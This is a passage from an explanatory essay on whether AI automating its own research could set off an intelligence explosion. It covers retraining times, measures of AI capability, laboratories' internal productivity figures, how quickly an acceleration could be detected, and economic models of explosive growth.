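Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. The simulations still reach infinity because retraining time can shrink without limit as the algorithms become more efficient. Ord expects training times to hit a limit, and notes that Eth and Davidson, who explored AI systems that speed up their own training, didn't propose that such improvements could go on forever.

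Companies would have a commercial reason to shorten their training runs as progress sped up. A company that waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so a very long run can produce a worse model than a shorter one that started later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

A simple calculation reproduces that figure. In Epoch AI's estimates, algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and the computing power that a dollar buys rises 1.35 times. Together they improve at a continuous rate of

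g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 a year

If a run of length L has to finish by a fixed date, what it achieves is proportional to L·e^(−gL), where g is the yearly rate at which technology improves. The exponential term reflects that a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. The result is largest when L = 1/g, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, g would be about 11.3 and the longest worthwhile run would be about a month.

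This limit gets shorter as progress speeds up, so it wouldn't block an acceleration. But any part of training that takes a fixed time, however good the algorithms are, could hold it back. Forethought's central estimate assumes that companies can divide training among enough chips, and Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. Some progress could still continue while the next model trains, because AI systems can use better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model without retraining from scratch.

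### From human speed to machine speed

If each round multiplies capability by about the same factor and generation times have a minimum, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through these phases:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability grows at a roughly constant percentage rate.
2. **Acceleration.** AI does more and more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
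3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The rounds are as short as they can get, and growth is steady again at a much higher rate.
4. **Levelling off.** Capability approaches a ceiling.

In the worked example, capability doubles in the first 12-month round. Its growth accelerates for about seven and a half years, then holds at 16-fold a year until capability nears a ceiling. A super-exponential formula could fit the period of acceleration very well, but its forecasts would go wrong as the rounds approached three months, long before capability reached any physical limit.

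The third phase depends on how much each round improves the AI, as well as how long the round takes. If each round added a fixed amount instead of multiplying capability, growth at machine speed would be linear. The ceiling could also be well below the best possible intelligence. Ord's list of what might set it includes the kind of chip, the kind of algorithm and a lack of training data in areas where knowledge is hard to put into words.

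In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord calls an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely. He argues that research involves choosing experiments and finding new concepts as well as writing code, and that progress might flatten out even if AI could do all of this work.

### How much a singularity would matter

Since nobody expects infinite capability, it is fair to ask whether ruling out a singularity changes very much. Suppose that, in the worked example, capability stops rising at a million times its starting level. The time taken to get there depends on the shortest possible round:

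| Shortest possible round | Years to a millionfold gain | Growth once rounds reach that length |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 8.8 | Never settles |
| 3 months | 9.2 | 16-fold a year |
| 6 months | 11.7 | 4-fold a year |
| 9 months | 15.5 | 2.5-fold a year |
| 12 months, so no acceleration | 20 | 2-fold a year |

A minimum round length of three months removes the singularity but delays the millionfold gain by only about five months. Raising the minimum from three months to nine delays the gain by more than six years. For planning, the length of a round therefore matters far more than whether the formula has a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and post-training.

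His own mathematical examples show that we can infer little about the speed of growth over any particular period from whether it leads to a singularity. In one, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. This never produces a singularity, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. The singularity comes after about a century, and in the first fifty years capability rises only from 1 to about 70.

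Ord doubts that a singularity in a measure such as METR's time horizon would make the rounds of AI research much shorter. He points out that the time horizon is somewhat like the average time between failures, which engineers often use to measure reliability and which becomes infinite once a machine stops failing. The time horizon could become infinite if an AI system completed every task of the kind in METR's tests, however long, even if the system still lacked other abilities such as creativity.

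Fast growth can be disruptive even if it doesn't accelerate. A steady pace ten times today's would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that even a temporary burst of five years' progress in one year could be dangerous, because people might never see the weaker systems whose smaller failures would have warned them.

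## Whether AI progress is already accelerating

People still do an essential part of AI research, so the timelines that begin with full automation have not started. But AI systems already help with the research and could be speeding it up. To find out, we have to ask separately whether AI progress is fast, whether it is getting faster, and whether AI is the reason. Progress can be fast without getting faster, and it can speed up only because companies buy more chips.

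### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. On this index, progress sped up once, around 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

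Steady gains on the index require exponential growth in the inputs to AI models. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Doubling training compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and tripling it adds about 7. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and one estimate from before coding agents found that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency counts the same as an equal increase in compute, the two together would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained recently. Ordinary growth in compute and algorithms could therefore explain the recent pace without any contribution from AI. But the same calculation also gives 16 to 18 points a year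 before 2024, so it doesn't explain why progress sped up, and there is little public data on training compute since 2024.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, also grew faster after 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, down from seven.

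It is harder to tell whether the doubling time is still falling. Anthropic lists three of its models, released about a year apart, with horizons of about 4 minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours. The horizon doubled 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second, so the doubling time rose from 2.7 months to 4. But METR's January table lists the middle model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes instead of 90. With that figure, the doubling times are 3.1 and 3.3 months, and the slowdown almost disappears. A conclusion about the trend shouldn't depend so much on one model's score, and METR later corrected a modelling choice that had raised recent scores by as much as a fifth.

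METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in early 2026, had already reached "at least" 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. Once a system completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of failures, and a horizon of 20 hours may be hard to distinguish from one of 60 hours. An acceleration that began now might therefore not show up in the time horizon until someone wrote longer tasks and paid skilled people to attempt them.

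### What the laboratories report about themselves

The timing suggests that coding agents did not cause the speed-up of 2024. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude models wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%. While AI took over most of the coding, the capabilities index kept rising at about its previous rate.

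AI's help may still have made a difference. If ideas are getting harder to find, research effort has to grow just to keep progress steady, and AI may have supplied some of that growth. Research also takes months to appear in a finished model, so the latest scores may reflect how people worked in 2025.

Figures from inside the companies are more direct. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how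 much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

AI has improved most at tasks where someone else has already chosen the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't imply that real training runs will speed up as much.

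Choosing what to do next is a better test of whether AI could run research by itself. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a bad next step, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is real evidence of better judgement, but because the first set included only researchers' bad choices, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

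OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A day of an agent's running time may be worth far more or less than a day of a person's work, so the ratio is weak evidence of research output. The number of experiments per person also reached a record among researchers who run them, but OpenAI had far more computing power than in 2025.

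OpenAI reports that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But for over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. This problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where Claude now writes so much code that people can't review it fast enough.

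In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. The rise is large, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Under Tadepalli's more generous assumption about bottlenecks, the limit would be about 2.2 times. Claude takes time to do its share, although it also speeds up work that people lead. Some of what it leads may also be work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as a clean-up of more than 800 small faults that one engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. These estimates fit with Anthropic's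 other finding, that AI has not caused a sustained twofold acceleration in the company's progress.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's report of rising success rates covers tasks that researchers decided to give to agents, so the rates could have risen because the agents got better or because people learned which tasks to give them.

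The companies choose what to measure and how, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying records. The companies also use AI models to judge some of the results. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether a Claude Code session succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for its success rates. When OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company had met the goal by its own metrics. Both companies publish findings that make their progress look less impressive, which is a reason to take the figures seriously, but an independent check would be more useful than another internal measure.

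### How strong the loop would have to be

Even a fourfold increase in researchers' output could be a one-off gain. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in terms of something a laboratory could measure, namely how much one more point on the capabilities index raises research productivity.

They begin with the returns to research effort, r. They take algorithms to be becoming three times as efficient each year, and research effort, which here includes both people and computing power for experiments, to be tripling as well. So

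r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

With r at 1, every 1% improvement in algorithms requires 1% more research effort to keep the pace from falling. A 1% improvement also adds about 0.065 points to the index, since the slope is 6.5. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if 0.065 points bring at least 1% more research effort, and

1% / 0.065 ≈ 15% per point

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

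To estimate the actual figure, the economists go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet along with Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point multiplied it by

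4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. At that rate, algorithms that became twice as efficient would add 4.5 points and raise research effort by just under half, when it would have to double. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the 16 points, not fourfold, to reach the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overestimate their gains, and they were describing their own output. Research also needs experiments, which don't speed up when staff do. If all of Anthropic's research had become four times as productive, we might expect the index to be climbing much faster, although the models this research produces may not be out yet.

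However, an average is a poor guide to the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average of 9% is consistent with a rise from 3% per point at the start to 15% at the end.

The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. It depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and the paper lists very different figures for that. Gundlach and colleagues put the rate at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, counting only pretraining. Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts it at tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Here is the same calculation with each rate, still assuming that research effort triples every year:

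| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

The rough estimate of 9% in the last row is already above the threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

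The paper also allows an estimate that doesn't rely on what staff say about their productivity. Data from a 2023 study on the tradeoff between better models and more copies imply that one index point is worth as much as running about 16 to 35% more copies. If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, the effect on all research depends on how much of the budget goes to running AI researchers. Even at the top of that range, about half of the research budget would have to go to running AI for one point to bring 15% more research effort. At the bottom, the whole budget would not quite be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with the shares for people and experiments. This supports their conclusion that the loop is too weak at present, although the tradeoff may have changed since 2023.

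AI companies hold most of the missing data. Outsiders don't know how much computing power recent models took to train, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. Staff numbers rarely separate researchers from everyone else. Above all, no study has measured how much a small increase in capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally like a randomised trial. An easier option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would show whether a shortage of computers is likely to limit AI researchers.

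Two of the paper's coauthors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Even if effective compute did grow that fast, the acceleration might be limited to narrow skills.

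### How late an observer would notice

Even with better data, an acceleration would take time to detect, because improvements arrive irregularly and a few quick ones in a row may be luck. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell an acceleration from steady growth.

In one model, efficiency jumps by a fixed percentage at random moments instead of rising smoothly. The model uses Chan and colleagues' starting doubling time of 4.5 months and exponent of 0.39. With jumps of 10%, the first should take about 19 days on average. Under steady growth the average wait stays the same, but in an intelligence explosion each jump makes later ones arrive about 3.8% faster, because 1.1^0.39 is about 1.038. Chance can easily hide a difference this small, since a single wait is often half or double the average.

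The observer looks at the first n waiting times and then decides whether growth is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. When the jumps are small, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error and ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each jump. For jumps of 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or about 0.037, and the formula gives about 29. The exact calculation gives 30. On average the thirtieth jump comes after 11.4 months, and the model's singularity after 17. By the time the observer can be confident, about two thirds of the expected time has gone and improvements are arriving three times as fast as at the start.

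Larger jumps leave even less time:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months until then | Expected months left | Arrival rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.7 times the first |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 3 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 89 times |

When improvements are small, an observer gets many data points early on and the randomness averages out, but when they are large, most of the acceleration has happened by the time the observer has seen several.

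Li and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. The calculation assumes an explosive value of r, and nobody knows how large a typical improvement in AI is. Their model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

Li and colleagues also make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, sees every improvement on the day it happens, and knows that any acceleration began with the first one. They expect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For jumps of 10%, that means about 48, which would take roughly 14 of the 17 months. An observer who checked again after every improvement would also need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak,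 no fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect it reliably.

Outsiders mostly see finished models, each of which combines many improvements from earlier months, so they have far fewer data points than this observer. Laboratory staff could also see directly whether each new model adds more to their research than the previous one did, perhaps well before they could tell from arrival times whether progress was accelerating.

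## When faster AI research speeds up the whole economy

However fast AI research became, it would make people outside the laboratories richer only if people used better AI to produce more goods and services, or to discover things that help others produce more. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated these as two routes to growth in a 2017 paper. Charles Jones (2025), in his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describes them as AI that helps make goods and AI that helps make ideas.

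Jones and Tonetti (2026) recount in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the 2017 paper noted growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both. The 2017 paper also emphasised that bottlenecks might limit the gains. Economists broadly accept these two points, and mostly disagree about what happens when AI can do much of the work but not all.

### Machines that build machines

A haulage company that buys twice as many lorries but hires no more drivers can't deliver twice as much. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, output can keep growing even when only one input grows. If it is below 1, output can't grow past a limit set by the input that stays fixed.

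*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models by Trammell and Korinek (2023), puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at no higher than 1 today. People can invest part of their output in more machines, but not in more workers. Growth in rich countries has therefore depended on technology that raises each worker's productivity by about 2% a year.

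Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. In the simplest version,

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K the number of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B how much each of them produces. If machines produce other machines, A is the number that one machine can build in a year. Once machines do nearly all the work, their number grows at the rate

sA − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. If a machine can build 0.3 machines a year, people reinvest half of output, and 5% of machines wear out, the economy grows by 10% a year. This needs no new ideas at all. If better technology raises A to 0.6, growth rises to 25% a year, and at 0.9 it reaches 40%.

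Ideas can make growth accelerate, as Davidson explained in his 2021 report. With the same technology, twice as many factories, machines and workers can make twice as much. If some of the extra workers are researchers, the technology also improves, so doubling every input more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. Growth accelerates only if people can use the extra output to buy more of every input, including labour, and machines that do people's work would make that possible again.

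The ideas equation shows how strong this feedback is. Let machines do the research as well as the production, so that K takes the place of L, and assume for simplicity that they never wear out:

dK/dt = sAK and dA/dt = δ·K^λ·A^(1−β)

With λ = 1 and β = 3, roughly Jones's figures for the whole US economy, the two equations imply that each doubling of the number of machines eventually raises A by about 19%, so the next doubling takes about 84% as long. If one doubling takes ten years, that doubling and all later ones together take about 63 years.

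Growth accelerates in this example even though ideas get harder to find very quickly, because machines build more machines and research only has to make the building a little faster. If machines did all the research but people still had to produce everything else, output and research spending would rise only in proportion to A. Growth would then accelerate only if the returns to research effort, r, were above 1, and with λ = 1 and β = 3 they are only a third. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

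Land and natural resources weaken the feedback, because nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek put their share of output below 5%. With a land share of 5% and technology improving at a constant rate, growth no longer accelerates, but it does settle at a much higher level:

growth rate of output = (growth rate of technology) / 0.05

Today capital earns about a third of output and the number of workers is roughly fixed, so the divisor is about 0.67. An economy that now grows by 2% a year would grow by about 27% a year. If machines also do the research, growth accelerates despite the fixed supply of land, as long as β is below 20 (again with λ = 1).

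### When some tasks stay scarce

These calculations assume that machines can do all the work. Suppose instead that production consists of many equally important tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, output is

Y = 1 / (average of 1/yᵢ)

At the start every yᵢ is 1, so output is 1. If AI then provides unlimited amounts of half the tasks, 1/yᵢ falls to zero for those tasks, the average of 1/yᵢ falls from 1 to 0.5, and output doubles. If it does so for 90% of the tasks, the average falls to 0.1 and output rises tenfold. Output remains limited until AI can do the last 10% as well.

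This treats the remaining tasks as if no more of them could get done than before. But the people whose work AI took over could help with the tasks that are left. If half of all workers become free and move to the other half of the tasks, twice as much of each of those tasks gets done, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. This is the same limit that Tadepalli's model places on research. The table gives the most that output could rise for different elasticities, as a multiple of its starting level:

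| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Half unlimited, other tasks unchanged | Half unlimited, freed workers move | 90% unlimited, other tasks unchanged | 90% unlimited, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The elasticity matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it for an economy in which AI does most of the work. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. They also note that this needn't match the elasticity between tasks, because companies can change which tasks they give to machines. Past estimates may therefore understate how well machines could replace people once AI can do more kinds of work.

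### Weak links in the American economy

Charles Jones calls the tasks that limit production "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The quality of the shuttle's other parts couldn't make up for the failed seals.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the computer as its main example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will make growth accelerate. He argues that the large gains will come late, because AI must first take over the vast majority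 of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

He also argues that weak links may bring the dangers forward even as they delay the benefits. Someone who wants to do damage has to break only one link, so a system that was superhuman only at programming could still help an attacker hack the financial system.

Software is only about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. In another of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. This matches an elasticity of about 0.2, with every other input unchanged. At an elasticity of 0.5 output would double, so the 19% shouldn't be treated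 as a forecast.

Jones and Tonetti divide the US economy into tasks and estimate how productive people and machines have been at each kind. They estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. A company that hands a task to a machine gains almost nothing at first, because it switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

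They calculate that if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity in the private business sector would have risen by only about an eighth as much by 2023, even with the same improvements in machines. This is good evidence that spreading machines to new tasks matters more than improving them at old ones. But the calculation depends on what the economists call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks companies had automated each year.

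They then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, US growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060.

These results are preliminary and have changed a lot. In an earlier version, Jones and Tonetti projected output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than without acceleration. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports growth of 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists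 take weak links.

### Better algorithms without a richer economy

AI research could accelerate while the economy hardly changes. Suppose AI systems could do every task in software research but nothing else. They might find training algorithms that are a thousand times as efficient and use them to run more and more AI researchers. People outside the laboratories would get better and cheaper software, but hospitals would still need as many nurses and building sites would still need as many bricklayers.

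A narrow capability, such as improving algorithms, can be enough for an intelligence explosion in software, but explosive economic growth requires machines that can do most of the tasks people now pay for. A more efficient algorithm adds to output when it makes existing uses of AI cheaper or lets AI do new kinds of work, but cutting a system's running cost to a thousandth doesn't help build a wall if the system can't lay bricks.

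The same applies to research in other fields. Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on a field with three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The table applies the formula from the worked example to a few cases, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and that people do the same amount of the remaining work as before. Each figure is a multiple of the speed of research without AI.

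| Share of research tasks AI does | AI 10 times as productive as people | AI 100 times as productive | AI unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

In a field where AI can do 30% of the tasks, making it ten times better at them speeds up research by less than 4%. Letting it do twice as many tasks helps far more. If drug research resembles the first row and software research the last, much better AI would transform how software is written but barely speed up drug research.

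However, narrow and broad capabilities may rise together. Companies train general-purpose models that can write code, answer medical questions and control other programs, and a better training method can improve all of these abilities at once. Trammell and Korinek describe progress in robotics as slower than progress in cognitive tasks, but faster progress in algorithms could spread to physical work by helping engineers design robots.

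### Feedback between software, chips and output

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress spreads between parts of the economy. In the model, a discovery in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The economists call this the technological feedback loop. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

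Three weak loops can thus add up to a strong one. As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of the AI research workforce leads to 0.6 of a doubling in the efficiency of software and 0.3 of a doubling in the performance of chips. It also raises output enough to pay for 0.2 of a doubling in the number of chips. Each of these enlarges the AI workforce in turn:

| Feedback included | Doublings caused by each earlier doubling | Result |
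|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.6 | Fades after 2.5 doublings in total |
| Software and better chips | 0.9 | Fades after 10 doublings in total |
| Software, better chips and more chips | 1.1 | Accelerates |

The software loop alone would fade, since its r is only 0.6. But estimates of r for software leave out whatever chips and higher output contribute, so they aren't enough to determine whether AI would make the whole economy accelerate.

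The economists also run a simulation, which they call simple, based on trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. This suggests that a little automation elsewhere could help carry an acceleration in software into the rest of the economy. In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists write that the boost to output depends on people using the new intelligence throughout the economy.

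The six years start when AI can do all software research, so they don't give a calendar date. A new generation of chips takes years to develop and manufacture, so six years allow only a few rounds of hardware improvement.

In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, income doesn't become infinite until about 2060, although the scenario also includes feedback between ideas and automation. The two models differ in how quickly automation reaches the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only after AI has taken over the last weak links, which takes decades. The past pace of automation is a reasonable guide to how fast companies adopt ordinary machines, but a poor one for AI that could learn most jobs.

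### The arguments over explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 report concluded that sufficiently advanced AI could plausibly bring explosive growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but thought nobody could yet be highly confident of it. Sceptics include Benjamin Jones and the innovation economist Matt Clancy, who debated the question with Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023.

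One sceptical argument is based on the past 150 years, when growth stayed steady despite the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet. As Conversable Economist notes, these inventions may have been needed just to keep growth from slowing.

Davidson replies that none of these technologies let people turn output into workers, so none restored the old feedback. Jones and Tonetti's model also gives this side some support. They fit it to the same steady past growth, yet growth in the model still speeds up for at least the next 50 years. But the record shows that a very important technology needn't change the growth rate, so the case for AI has to depend on it replacing labour much more completely than earlier machines did.

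Clancy and Benjamin Jones both doubt that automating most tasks would be enough to speed up the whole economy, because people may remain essential to the remaining tasks for a long time. This is the best-supported sceptical argument, since such bottlenecks would also explain why growth stayed at 2% despite so much past automation.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the remaining tasks become more valuable as the others get cheaper, which gives companies a reason to automate them. In a simple model of this incentive by Trammell and Korinek, a robot's cost stays the same while wages keep rising, so the robot eventually becomes cheaper than a worker even if nobody improves it. The argument assumes that someone can build machines to do every task at some price, and that wages rise long enough to reach that price.

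The worked example shows how fast automation would have to be for output to grow by 30% a year. With an elasticity of 0.5 and freed workers moving to other tasks, output is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks that people still do. That share would therefore have to shrink by about 12% a year, halving roughly every five years. If workers couldn't move, it would have to shrink by 23% a year. These figures assume that AI can do unlimited amounts of its tasks. If it can't, the share would have to shrink faster.

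Another objection is that research in other fields, as in AI, can't keep speeding up in proportion to the number of researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, automating that research would still probably produce a technological explosion, though possibly a later one. If machines can also do production work, they can build more machines without any research, so slow research would weaken the case for accelerating growth more than the case for fast growth.

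Fast growth through machines has physical limits because factories and mines need energy and materials. If production requires a resource in fixed supply, growth eventually stops, however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to happen in the foreseeable future. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight, and rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, so miners could extract more of them given enough energy. Even with enough resources, though, mines and power stations might not be able to expand by 30% a year.

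People might also spend the extra output instead of investing it. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, they wouldn't cut their saving quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating. Governments could still forbid or delay some uses of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the strength of regulation as one of the main open questions, and economic models provide little information about it.

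Estimates of AI's near-term effect on growth are far below 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti cite one by Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and arrived at 0.7 points. Both estimates are for a decade in which AI takes over only some tasks, so they don't rule out explosive growth later if AI can do nearly all of them, which is the case Davidson considers.

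Some work might stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, along with human oversight of AI. If such work made up a tenth of all tasks and AI could do the rest without limit, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap output at between ten and a hundred times its starting level. But an economy growing by 30% a year would take about nine years to grow tenfold and about 18 years to grow a hundredfold. Even a permanent bottleneck could therefore allow a decade or two of explosive growth, if AI took over everything else fast enough.

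## How much sooner transformative outcomes would arrive

AI that could do nearly every task might make the economy grow by 30% a year, but somebody would first have to invent it, build the machines it needs and persuade firms to use it. A new drug or material discovered with AI's help also has to be tested, approved and manufactured. AI would speed up some of these stages far more than others, and when transformative outcomes arrive depends mostly on the slow ones.

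### Adding up the stages

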